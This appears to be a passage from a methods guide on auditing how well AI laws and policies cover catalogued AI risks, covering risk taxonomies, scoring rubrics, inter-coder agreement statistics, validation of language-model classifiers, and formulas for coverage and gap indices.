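AIR 2024 includes a category on disempowering workers because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned undue surveillance of workers, worse jobs and related harms. None of the company policies used to build the list covers this category. Scoring the order against AIR 2024 therefore gives the order credit for covering a category that it supplied. To detect this kind of circularity, an auditor can look for categories whose only source is one of the laws being scored.

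The circularity disappears when the list and the corpus share no documents. Now that the order has been revoked, the category on workers is useful for checking whether any current law addresses the same concern.

A list drawn from law also reflects the lawmakers' values. AIR 2024 has a category called "disrupting social order", which includes "subverting state authority" and comes from Chinese regulations and companies. A country that protects criticism of the government would appear to have a gap in this category. AIR 2024 itself describes Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid some of these risks as censorship. An auditor should remove such categories, or at least mark them as ones a good law need not cover.

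### Categories that overlap or that scorers cannot recognise

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could belong under either misinformation or malicious actors. Their database puts each risk only in its most relevant category, but a person scoring a law may mark every category that seems to fit. A ban on fake election videos could count towards both "loss of a shared reality" and "disinformation and surveillance at scale", which would raise the law's score by 8 percentage points instead of 4.

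Risks may overlap if their columns cite the same provision or have nearly identical totals. In the federal corpus that Hung and colleagues scored, 87 documents mention unfair discrimination and 84 mention unequal performance across groups. These may not be the same documents, but the totals are close enough to justify checking. The check is easy if the provision behind each filled cell has been recorded.

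Other categories are hard to identify in a legal text. The MIT list defines "governance failure" as inadequate regulation and oversight that cannot keep up with AI. In a sense, every AI law is a response to that risk. Hung and colleagues therefore count a document only if it describes how governance might fail, not if it merely describes governance structures. This rule keeps laws from qualifying automatically, but oddly, it gives a statute no credit for creating a well-funded inspectorate and counts criticism of weak oversight in a preamble as a mention.

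Language models classified 267 of the 684 documents as mentioning governance failure, more than any other risk except attacks on AI systems. But according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the models interpret this category too poorly for its high ranking to be used. "Competitive dynamics", with 251 documents, is also easy to misclassify. The risk is that a race between developers or countries leads to unsafe systems, but a text that urges a country to win the race uses much the same vocabulary.

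Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders can reliably sort new risks with their taxonomy. Before scoring a whole corpus, an auditor should try the definitions on a sample of provisions, then rewrite or drop any category that people cannot apply.

Slattery and colleagues number cyberattacks and weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, but Hung and colleagues reverse the two numbers. Merging the two datasets by number would swap the results for these risks, so matching them by name is safer.

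### New risks and old lists

A list can also be too old to include a risk. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or passing on one another's errors. The repository's first version, from August 2024, had no subdomain for them. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* mentions the new subdomain in its summary of the changes that brought the collection to 65 documents. The repository reached that size in April 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

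Adding the subdomain for multi-agent risks barely changes an overall score. The Consumer AI Act would have covered 26% of the original 23 subdomains, compared with 25% of the current 24. But the addition does change the list of gaps. Hung and colleagues found that only nine federal documents mention multi-agent risks and only one covers them in detail, which a study using the 2024 list could not have reported.

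The delay builds up as researchers describe the risk, the list's makers add it, and users update their copies. Only 7% of the documents behind the current repository discuss multi-agent risks. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, still described the MIT list as having 23 categories.

An auditor should record the version of the list and compare its date with those of the newest laws in the corpus. A column for duties that fit no category also helps. If duties from several recent laws end up there, the list probably needs a new entry. The column will not reveal a risk that both the legislators and the list's makers have overlooked, so the auditor should also read recent research on AI risks.

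### A second list from the law's own promises

To test a law against its makers' own aims, an auditor needs a second list, written from the law's stated purposes.

1. Copy every passage that says what the law is for or which dangers prompted it.
2. Split combined promises, such as the six or more in the purpose clause of the EU's AI Act.
3. Rewrite each promise as a risk, stating who or what could suffer and how. The AI Act's promise to protect the environment might become "building and running AI systems causes pollution or uses too much energy or water". The risk should be as broad as the promise.
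4. Finish the list before reading the duties, or have someone else write it. Otherwise it is tempting to narrow each promise to fit what the law delivers.

The list must not draw on the duties themselves, because the law would then score 100% automatically.

A law can claim to address many more risks than its binding duties cover. By the AIR team's count, EU rules name 23 of the 45 third-level categories when recitals are included, but the AI Act's mandatory requirements cover only seven. This comparison overstates the difference, because the 23 also include risks named in the EU's general data-protection law, which has binding duties of its own. A fair test compares the risks a law claims to address with those covered by the same law's duties.

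Suppose the stated aim in the Consumer AI Act's purpose clause is to protect the public from unfair treatment, misuse of personal data, fraud and harmful content. The Act imposes duties for the first three risks but none for the last. Unfair treatment corresponds to two MIT subdomains and each of the other risks to one, so the auditor can combine the Act's list with MIT's.

| | Duty in the Act | No duty in the Act |
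|---|---|---|
| Promised | 4 subdomains: unfair discrimination, unequal performance, loss of privacy, fraud | 1 subdomain: toxic content |
| Not promised | 2 subdomains: attacks on AI systems, lack of transparency | 17 subdomains |

The missing duty on toxic content is a failure by the legislators' own standard. Nobody said this Act would deal with the 17 subdomains in the last cell, so leaving them out is not a failure by that standard. They are risks to look for in the country's other laws, including general law. Averaging the two scores, 75% and 25%, would hide this difference. It is clearer to report that the Act has duties for three of its four stated aims, all but harmful content, and for six of the 24 subdomains in the December 2025 version of the MIT list.

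## Scoring the text, by hand and with language models

Once the laws and risks are chosen, the next step is coding, in which a coder reads each text, compares it with written criteria (a rubric) and records a score for each risk. Hung and colleagues used a language model to score 684 documents on 24 risks each, for a total of 16,416 scores. Both people and models make mistakes in coding, so a coverage figure means little until someone has measured how many.

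### Whole documents or single provisions

Scoring whole documents is faster and is good enough for showing which subjects a government writes about, but it doesn't record which passages a score is based on. In the invented Hiring Software Act, the preamble mentions leaks of applicants' data and the body sets out duties to test for bias. A coder who gives the Act a single score for each risk has to remember which risk appeared in which part, and nobody can check the scores without rereading the Act. A single score also can't show that a longer act binds agencies in one section and employers in another.

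Scores for provisions avoid these problems because each one is tied to a particular passage. But they can mislead, because legislators spread the parts of a duty across different sections. In the Texas AI statute, the section that bans social scoring contains neither the definition of "governmental entity" nor the penalties. A coder who saw only that section would conclude that an agency faces no penalty for violating it.

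To score a provision, the coder also needs the definitions, exceptions and penalty sections. Scoring each provision separately keeps detail that a single document score would lose, and an auditor can still compute document scores afterwards, for example by taking the best provision's score on each risk.

### Taking a clause apart

Institutional grammar is a method for dividing a rule into standard parts. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed it in 1995. Texas's ban on social scoring divides as follows.

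| Part | Section 552.053 |
|---|---|
| Who | "A governmental entity" |
| Must, may or must not | "may not" |
| Do what | Use or deploy an AI system that classifies people by behaviour or personal characteristics |
| Under what conditions | With the intent to assign a score that may lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, among other harms |
| Or else what | Nothing in this section; elsewhere in the chapter, penalties that the attorney general can seek after 60 days' notice |

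On Franklin's rubric, which runs from 0 to 3, a missing part can lower a text's score. A text gets 0 if it does not mention the risk and 1 if it only acknowledges it. It gets 2 if it sets out specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back them up.

| Version of the clause | What it lacks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The ban, with the chapter's penalties | Nothing | 3 |
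| The same ban in a statute with no penalties or enforcer | Or else what | 2 |
| "Agencies should not use AI systems that score people by their behaviour" | A binding "must not", and or else what | 2 |
| "Social scoring threatens personal freedom" | Everything except the subject | 1 |

Removing the penalty lowers the score by one point. Changing "may not" to "should not" does not lower it further, because the rubric scores recommendations the same as requirements. An auditor of binding law would want to distinguish the two.

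Franklin's definitions do not settle how to score a provision that does not say who must comply. One coder might give "Social scoring must not occur" a 2 because it looks like a specific requirement, while another might give it a 1 because no identifiable person can breach it. A rubric needs a written rule for such cases before coding starts, and the sensible rule is to count these provisions as mentions.

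A missing condition usually makes a rule cover more. Without the words about intent, the Texas ban would cover more systems, because an agency could not defend itself by citing its purpose. So a coder can't just count how many of the five parts are present. The coder also needs to check the "or else" against the "who", because a penalty section that applies only to private companies does not help enforce a ban that applies to agencies.

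### Franklin's matrix

In April 2026, Franklin used this rubric to score 21 instruments against 29 risks. The mean score across the 609 cells was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the resulting cells scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Almost all the 3s went to the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

These figures do not describe enacted law, because the instruments scored include NIST's voluntary framework, the Bletchley Declaration (a statement governments signed at a 2023 summit) and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Franklin chose the instruments for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI. Franklin reports that no voluntary framework reached a 3 on any risk. The share of 3s therefore depends heavily on how many voluntary texts are in the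 sample, and adding ten more company policies would lower it even if no law changed.

The 2% refers to categories, and each category's score is an average over its risks. A law with an enforced duty on one risk and nothing on the others in that category therefore gets a low category score, so the share of individual risks with an enforced provision could be well above 2%. The mean is also hard to interpret. A score of 0.64 could come from a corpus that merely mentioned a risk in 64% of its cells, or from one with enforced duties in about 21% of its cells and nothing in the rest.

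Franklin reports that no company policy scored 3 on any risk, but also that Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on two of the eight categories. These results are inconsistent if category scores are averages of the risk scores, because a policy that never scores above 2 on a risk cannot average 2.3. A second coder would probably have caught this, but Franklin chose the instruments and scored them alone. The scores, excerpts and reasoning are all public, so a reader can trace the error.

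The broad pattern may well hold if the documents are scored again, since 88% of the category cells scored 0 or 1. It is based on one careful reader's scores for prominent AI governance documents of every kind.

### A one-sentence ban under the MIT rubric

Hung and colleagues use a rubric that runs from 1 to 3 to score how well a document covers a risk. A document gets a 1 if it does not mention the risk. It gets a 2, for "minimal" coverage, if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and gives no specific mitigations or governance measures. A 3, for "good" coverage, requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

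Suppose a statute says "No person may sell software that imitates a real person's voice without that person's consent", and another section sets a fine. The ban is too specific to fit the definition of a 2, but it doesn't fit the definition of a 3 because it is one sentence long and sets out no procedure. A coder who follows the guidance on length will give it a 2.

| Text | Franklin's score (0–3) | MIT score (1–3) |
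|---|---|---|
| The one-sentence ban, with a fine | 3 | Probably 2 |
| Two pages of voluntary advice on how to check consent | 2 | 3 |
| A preamble that expresses concern about cloned voices | 1 | 2 |
| No mention of cloned voices | 0 | 1 |

The rubrics rank the ban and the advice in opposite orders, and the MIT rubric gives the ban the same score as the preamble. If a country regulated AI only through short, well-enforced bans, its laws would appear to have no depth.

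Counting detail still has some value. Hung and colleagues argue that detailed and consistent rules let companies predict how an agency will enforce them, but that overly specific rules can promote the wrong safeguard. Under a bare ban on "unsafe" AI, everyone would have to guess what was prohibited. But length is a poor measure of clarity, since the sentence about voice software is perfectly clear.

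The rubric also has an easier standard for sectors than for risks. A document has good coverage of health care, for example, if it clearly describes measures, controls or obligations, typically in several sentences, even if it includes no procedures. These scores are therefore not evidence that federal documents treat sectors more thoroughly than risks.

An auditor can record the five grammatical parts of each provision in separate columns, and its length in a sixth, instead of choosing between the rubrics. Anyone can then use the same record to calculate either score or propose a better rubric.

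### Training coders and settling disputes

A rubric that seems clear to its author often confuses other people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) reports this problem in its coding of 981 task listings from the website RentAHuman. The entire first round of coding was replaced. Before the second round, two new coders tried out a revised codebook and found that the original had left some terms undefined. Agreement then improved on 12 of 13 features and stayed the same on the other.

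Scoring legal texts may also require legal training. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts attended a training session on the EU's AI Act, then judged how likely it was that AI systems complied with particular articles. Three experts reviewed each excerpt, scored it from 1 to 5 and wrote out their reasons. Written reasons take time, but they show whether two coders disagree about the law or have read different sentences.

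The coders must work independently, and researchers must calculate the coders' agreement before anyone discusses the results. A third person can then settle the disputes. In the RentAHuman study, the adjudicator saw both coders' answers but none of the discarded first-round labels, and resolved 873 of the 981 listings, including many that the coders had flagged as ambiguous or that differed from the first-round labels. That is a lot of adjudication for a study with good agreement, and anyone designing a legal audit should plan for it.

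### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Suppose two coders read the same 100 provisions and decide whether each one covers fraud.

| | Coder B: covered | Coder B: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: covered | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: not covered | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 provisions, but neither marked 85 of those as covering fraud. Of the 15 provisions that at least one coder marked as covering fraud, they agree on only five.

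Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each coder marked 10% of the provisions at random, both would choose "covered" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not covered" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A coder who marked all 100 provisions "not covered" would also agree with coder A 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0. If each coder had marked half the provisions as covered and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. Most cells in a coverage table are empty, so raw agreement on the whole table will almost always be high, even when kappa is low.

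Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common the category is. Suppose two coders each have a 90% chance of classifying any provision correctly, whether or not it covers the risk, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the provisions cover the risk but 0.28 if only 5.7% do.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which examined posts on a social network for AI agents, had these proportions. One language model found one kind of claim in 5.7% of the posts. The researchers had a second model check a sample in which half the posts contained the claim, and they warn that the resulting kappas do not apply to the full collection. The two models also agreed less when the rubric required them to infer what a post only implied. This is a reason to ask legal coders what the text states, such as the subject of a sentence, before asking what the legislature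 was worried about.

Small samples make kappa unstable too. With only 100 texts, one changed label can greatly shift a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Kappa behaves similarly. If two coders each mark two of 100 provisions as "covered" and only one provision is marked by both, kappa is 0.49. If one coder then changes that provision to "not covered", kappa falls to about zero.

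Statistics with different formulas are not comparable either. AGORA's team used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give the coders in the table 0.88, twice their kappa. AGORA's overall score of 0.83 is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on its rare tags than a kappa of 0.83 would be.

On a scale such as 0 to 3, weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close. The RentAHuman coders used a scale from 0 to 5, gave the same score to 81.8% of listings and had a weighted kappa of 0.90. Their kappa was 0.80 for whether a listing scored at least 4. If a study's main finding depends on a threshold, such as the share of documents with "good" coverage, the agreement at that threshold is the figure to report.

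### The MIT and Georgetown pipeline

Hand-coding is practical for a few dozen AI statutes but not for the law as a whole. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) counts over 54,000 sections in the US Code, 1.8 million in state statutes and 2.2 million in state regulations. At five minutes a section, one person would need about 75 years of full-time work to read the state statutes.

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tested a way to automate the work on AGORA's documents. According to CSET, the Georgetown center that runs AGORA and supplied two of the researchers, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. It chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents by risk, sector and other features. Hung and colleagues add that the six documents came from several US jurisdictions.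 The team compared different approaches on cost, consistency and how closely the models agreed with people.

Neither CSET's summary nor the footnote in which Hung and colleagues describe the pilot gives a figure for that agreement. The footnote identifies Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best performer of the five models tested, but it could have matched the reviewers nearly every time or only more often than the other four did.

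The team revised the pipeline in April 2026. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), it now covered more than 1,000 documents and also classified the stages of an AI system's life, the legal status of each text and the kinds of system involved. A blog post by learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, summarizes the accompanying report: the team replaced the five-point scale with a three-point one, which it considered more reliable, and wrote new prompts to make the model less overconfident. The rubric that Hung and colleagues printed in September does use a three-point scale.

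A scale with fewer points should make it easier for coders to agree, since they no longer have to separate neighboring scores. However, the three-point scale has no level for a short but binding rule.

The team is frank about the errors that remain. MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when it contains general language about governance, and that the scores show broad patterns "rather than precise measurements". The summary by learnbydoingwithsteven mentions three more specific problems:

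- The model treats broad terms such as "risk management" as coverage of governance failure.
- It confuses neighboring stages of a system's life, such as deployment and later monitoring, and applies them to too many documents.
- It has trouble recognising a sector unless the document names it explicitly.

The scoring overcounts mentions of risks because of general governance language, and it probably undercounts mentions of sectors because it depends on explicit sector names. For example, a rule about "clinicians" might not register as health care.

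The most serious problem is with the governance failure category, which Hung and colleagues still count despite the MIT AI Risk Initiative's warning about its ranking. In their results, 107 of the 267 documents that mention governance failure also have good coverage of it, which ranks it fifth among the 24 risks for depth. The rubric in their prompt excludes mere descriptions of governance structures, but the model may not follow this rule, and only a comparison with human scores on this category would show whether it does. Until then, the simplest precaution is to repeat any analysis without the category, as Hung and colleagues did for AI welfare.

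### What six documents can validate

A test on six documents can reveal major failures, such as a definition that every reviewer reads differently or a model that applies only half the rubric. It also shows how much each approach costs. Scoring six documents on 24 risks produces 144 scores per coder, which may be enough to rule out a bad model.

Six documents are far too few to establish an error rate for any one risk. If a model scored fraud correctly in all six, its true error rate on fraud could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. Scoring it correctly in 60 out of 60 documents would lower that ceiling to about 5%. Having 144 scores in total does not solve the problem, because a long or badly organised document can cause mistakes on many risks at once.

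The problem is worse for risks that few documents cover. Six documents drawn at random from the 684 would have about an 8% chance of including any of the nine that the model marked for multi-agent risks. A pilot of this size therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the model can find the risks that later appear as gaps.

Picking the best of five models adds a bias. Even if all five were equally good, one would score highest on these six documents by chance, and its results would overstate how well it does on the next hundred. The team has also changed the scale and the prompts since the pilot, so the October 2025 comparison tested a different procedure from the one used for the 2026 figures.

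Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between people varied widely across coding tasks and sometimes fell below the usual threshold for reliable content analysis. Those coders had no training, no practice round and no chance to reconcile their answers, so a trained team would probably agree more. A fair test of a model compares how much it disagrees with people to how much they disagree with one another, which requires at least two people to score every test document.

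The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is still under way and that it is using spot-checks in the meantime to find and fix mistakes. Spot-checks improve the tool, but its error rate has to be measured on documents the team hasn't spot-checked, because the team has already adjusted the prompts to fix the mistakes it found. A newer model will probably make fewer mistakes than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, but anyone who switches to one needs to test it the same way and rescore every document, so that a change of model isn't mistaken for a change in the law.

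### Correcting a total for known errors

An auditor who knows a model's sensitivity and specificity can correct its totals for errors. Sensitivity is the share that the model marks correctly among the documents that cover a risk. Specificity is the share that it correctly leaves unmarked among the documents that do not.

Suppose 100 of 1,600 documents cover fraud, and both rates are 90%. The model correctly marks 90 of the 100 but wrongly marks 150 of the other 1,500, so most of its marks are wrong even though it classifies 90% of all documents correctly. Its 240 marks put the share of documents covering fraud at 15%, when the true share is 6.25%.

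The observed share combines the correct marks and the false ones:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.8 = 6.25%.

The correction matters most for rare risks. With the same error rates, an observed share of 40% becomes 37.5%, while an observed share of 10% becomes zero. The result also depends heavily on specificity, which the next table varies while keeping the observed share at 15% and sensitivity at 90%.

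| Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 95% | 11.8% |
| 90% | 6.25% |
| 86% | 1.3% |
| 80% | −7.1% |

A negative share is impossible, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong for this risk. Six documents are too few to distinguish a specificity of 80% from one of 95%, so they can't support a correction either.

An auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each risk. Even if all nine of the model's marks for multi-agent risks were false, its specificity on that risk would be almost 99%. Its specificity on governance failure is presumably much lower. If it were 75%, and sensitivity were 95%, the share of documents covering governance failure would fall from the observed 39% to 20% after correction. Nobody has published those two rates, so the 20% only illustrates how large the correction could be. On a three-point scale, an auditor also has to correct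 the share of documents with any mention separately from the share with good coverage.

To estimate the rates, people should score two random samples without seeing the model's answers, one of documents the model marked and one of documents it did not. The unmarked sample has to be large. In the fraud example, only 10 of the 1,360 unmarked documents cover fraud, and a sample of 100 would miss all ten about half the time.

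Even a perfect correction applies only to the total. It can show that about 150 of the 240 marks are false, but not which ones. A study that names particular laws, or claims that no law addresses a risk, still needs someone to read the relevant provisions.

### A larger test on state law

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) gave Stanford's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) a much more demanding test, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The reference answers came from a survey that attorneys for the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling each year.

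STARA scores provisions in context. It splits a legal code into sections, records each one's place in the hierarchy, and attaches the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions. An optional keyword filter reduces the number of sections but may discard relevant ones. A language model then classifies each remaining section by whether it meets the user's criteria. Afane and colleagues compared STARA with the survey tools of two commercial legal databases.

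| System | Accuracy | Precision (share of "yes" answers that were right) | Recall (share of true "yes" cases found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| STARA, after corrections to the reference answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

A coverage study that relied on Lexis+ AI would have reported many false gaps, because the tool had low recall (also called sensitivity) and missed most of the laws it should have found. One that relied on Westlaw AI would have found few gaps and credited many states with laws they do not have. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to leave out of its prompts most of the background they gave the other systems.

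The corrections were needed because some of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually the attorneys' omissions. The attorneys had listed ten states with self-employment assistance. STARA found nine of them and five more: Maryland and Vermont had active programs, California and Washington had statutes authorizing programs that were not running, and Minnesota had an equivalent program under another name. So even a careful, expensive human survey can report gaps that don't exist.

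The 92% is still somewhat generous. The researchers, some of whom had helped develop STARA, mainly rechecked questions where its answers differed from the attorneys'. This could raise its score but not lower it, because any question that STARA and the attorneys both got wrong still counted as correct. They did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so those tools' scores are comparable with STARA's 83% but not its 92%.

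The 94% precision also would not carry over to a search for rare AI risks, because nearly half the answers in the corrected test were "yes". With the same error rates, precision would fall to about half if only 5% of provisions addressed the risk. All the systems sometimes confused related legal concepts or misread exceptions. In an audit of AI law, a system that misread an exception could record a duty for a company that the statute exempts.

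## Turning scores into coverage figures

Hung and colleagues report 16,416 scores for their 684 federal documents. Of these, 2,628 (16%) record at least a mention of the risk, and 796 (5%) record good coverage. A study has to combine so many scores into a summary figure, and the formula it chooses can matter as much as the choice of laws. Federal coverage of the 24 risks comes out at 5% or 92%, depending on the formula.

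### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that give the risk good coverage, the top score on the rubric.

breadth = documents that mention the risk / all documents

depth = documents with good coverage of the risk / documents that mention it

Attacks on AI systems, for example, have a breadth of 332/684, or 48.5%, and a depth of 73/332, or 22.0%.

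| Risk | Documents that mention it | With good coverage | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 5.6% | 44.7% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
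| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 2.3% | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 1.3% | 11.1% |

No risk reaches a depth of 50%. Only four exceed 30% in breadth: the top three in the table and governance failure, the category that the model gets wrong. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write more about risks that resemble subjects they already regulate, such as security and privacy, than about socioeconomic risks, which raise disputes over who should gain and who should lose, or multi-agent risks, which are new and technical. That is plausible, but the corpus contains so many sections of defense acts that security would score higher than jobs anyway.

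Depth is easy to misread because it is a share of only the documents that mention a risk. Toxic content has twice the depth of attacks on AI systems, yet 73 documents cover attacks well and only 17 cover toxic content well. Officials could also raise depth by leaving out brief mentions. If 100 of the documents that mention attacks only briefly had omitted them, depth would have risen from 22% to 31% with no change in anyone's protection. Multiplying breadth by depth avoids this problem because it gives the share of all documents with good coverage, which is 10.7% for attacks and 2.5% for toxic content.

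A single document can also change depth a lot when few documents mention a risk. Depth for multi-agent risks would rise from 11% to 22% if one more of the documents that already mention them covered them well, or to 20% if a new document did. Hung and colleagues warn readers about this and mark every risk that 34 or fewer documents mention.

The same two figures can be calculated for sectors. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, both with a depth of about 68%. Health care appears in 170 and finance in 93, both with a depth of about 39%. Whether 93 documents are too few for finance depends on how much coverage the sector needs, which can't be determined from the documents.

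### A survey of 272 experts

Hung and colleagues measured need using a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This is meant to resolve disagreements that come from misunderstanding, so that only real ones remain.

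The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability as a combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how far people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity is how much harm would follow if the hazard occurred. They count a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fall within one point of the median and more than 60% fall exactly on it.

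Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Finance had a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, with consensus on all but two. Experts agreed most about the extremes and much less about moderate vulnerability, so the ratings for finance are among the firmer ones.

These ratings are an awkward measure of how much law a sector needs. The definition of vulnerability does not account for existing rules, even though a bank can be both highly exposed to fraud and closely supervised. The panel was also international, while the documents are American. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers.

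They also left AI welfare out of their charts, because experts had interpreted the question differently and no sector in the survey represented the AI systems themselves. Hung and colleagues do include the AI welfare ratings in their main index, but they also report the results without them.

### Working out a gap: fraud in finance

To compare the documents with the ratings, Hung and colleagues calculate a sector share for every pair of risk and sector, which is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. For example, 160 documents mention fraud, and 20% of those (about 32) also mention finance.

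They then rescale the experts' median so that the top rating, 5, becomes 1.0. The attention divergence is the difference between the rescaled rating and the sector share:

attention divergence = vulnerability − sector share = 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80

The integrated governance divergence adds depth. Here depth is the share of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that provide good coverage. If it is zero, multiplying by it would wipe out the mentions too, so the study raises every depth towards a floor of 0.1:

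adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth

coverage = √(sector share × adjusted depth)

integrated divergence = vulnerability − coverage

Finding the depth for fraud in finance would require the underlying data, so this example assumes it equals the depth for finance as a whole, 36/93 or 0.387. The adjusted depth is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.387 = 0.448. Coverage is √(0.20 × 0.448), or 0.30, and the integrated divergence is about 0.70. The assumption has a limited effect on the divergence, which would be 0.86 if no document had good coverage and 0.55 if every document did.

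Each sector has 24 such gaps, one per risk. To get a single score for the sector, the study squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root:

sector score = √(sum of squared gaps / 24)

Finance has the highest score for attention divergence. In each of the seven risk domains, fewer than 30% of the documents mention finance. When depth is included, finance and health care have the two highest scores, and the gaps for information and national security are also wider than when only breadth is measured. Public administration appears in more than half the documents in every domain and has one of the smallest gaps in attention.

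A sector with high coverage can still have gaps for particular risks. Experts agreed that national security is among the sectors most vulnerable to false information, but only 44% of the documents on false information mention national security.

### How the formula shapes the result

A vulnerability rating and a share of documents have no common unit. Subtracting the share from the rating assumes that a sector rated 5 should appear in every document on the risk. For the 17 risks on which finance is rated 5, the gap therefore can't be negative, however many documents mention finance. Under the usual rescaling, in which 1 becomes 0, a sector rated 3 would have to appear in half the documents to avoid a shortfall. Only three of the 14 sectors (national security, public administration and scientific services) appear in more than half the corpus, so most of the others will look neglected almost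 regardless of what the documents contain.

The formula also gives better results for long lists of sectors than for targeted laws. Suppose all 14 sectors are extremely vulnerable to fraud and Congress passes 14 excellent statutes, one for each. Each sector then appears in one document out of 14, so its share is 0.07 and its attention divergence is 0.93. If Congress had instead published a single leaflet naming all 14 sectors, every divergence would be zero.

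Sector share does not account for how many documents address the risk. If all nine documents on multi-agent risks mentioned finance, the sector share would be 1.0 and the attention divergence zero, although 675 of the 684 documents never mention the risk. Hung and colleagues caution that shares based on so few documents are unstable, because one document can change them a lot.

Squaring the gaps removes their sign, so the score alone doesn't show whether a sector's coverage falls short of its vulnerability or exceeds it. For example, suppose two sectors have a rescaled vulnerability of 0.5 on every risk, but one appears in 10% of the documents and the other in 90%. Their gaps are 0.4 and −0.4, yet both score 0.4. The study's chart of average vulnerability against average sector share shows the direction of the gap. In a table, a signed average beside the score would show it too.

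Squaring also gives large gaps extra weight. A sector with a gap of 0.8 on half its risks and none on the rest scores 0.57, while a sector with a gap of 0.4 on every risk scores 0.40. This weighting is defensible because one badly neglected risk may do more damage than several slightly neglected ones, but it is a judgement about harm and should be stated as one.

Adding depth narrows the gap whenever the adjusted depth is higher than the sector share. In the fraud example, it reduced the gap from 0.80 to 0.70, even though most documents on finance lack detail. With the same adjusted depth of 0.448, the gap for a sector that appears in 70% of the documents would grow from 0.30 to 0.44. Arithmetic may therefore be part of the reason that frequently mentioned sectors such as information and national security look worse on the integrated measure.

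Hung and colleagues ran two robustness checks. When they lowered the floor from 0.1 to 0.05, health care and national security swapped places, but the overall pattern held. They also removed AI welfare, which no document mentions and which therefore adds its full vulnerability to every sector's gaps. A few neighboring sectors then changed places, but finance still had the largest gap in attention. These checks are useful, but neither varies the subtraction, the squaring or the corpus.

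Comparing ranks is a stricter test because it does not require a common unit. Experts rank finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, but it ranks tenth of 14 by number of documents. That mismatch does not depend on any of the formulas. Health care is in the middle, at seventh, so the claim that it is neglected depends more on the index. Both findings apply only to AI-specific text, because the corpus excludes older banking and health law.

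### Enacted law, split statutes and a swapped description

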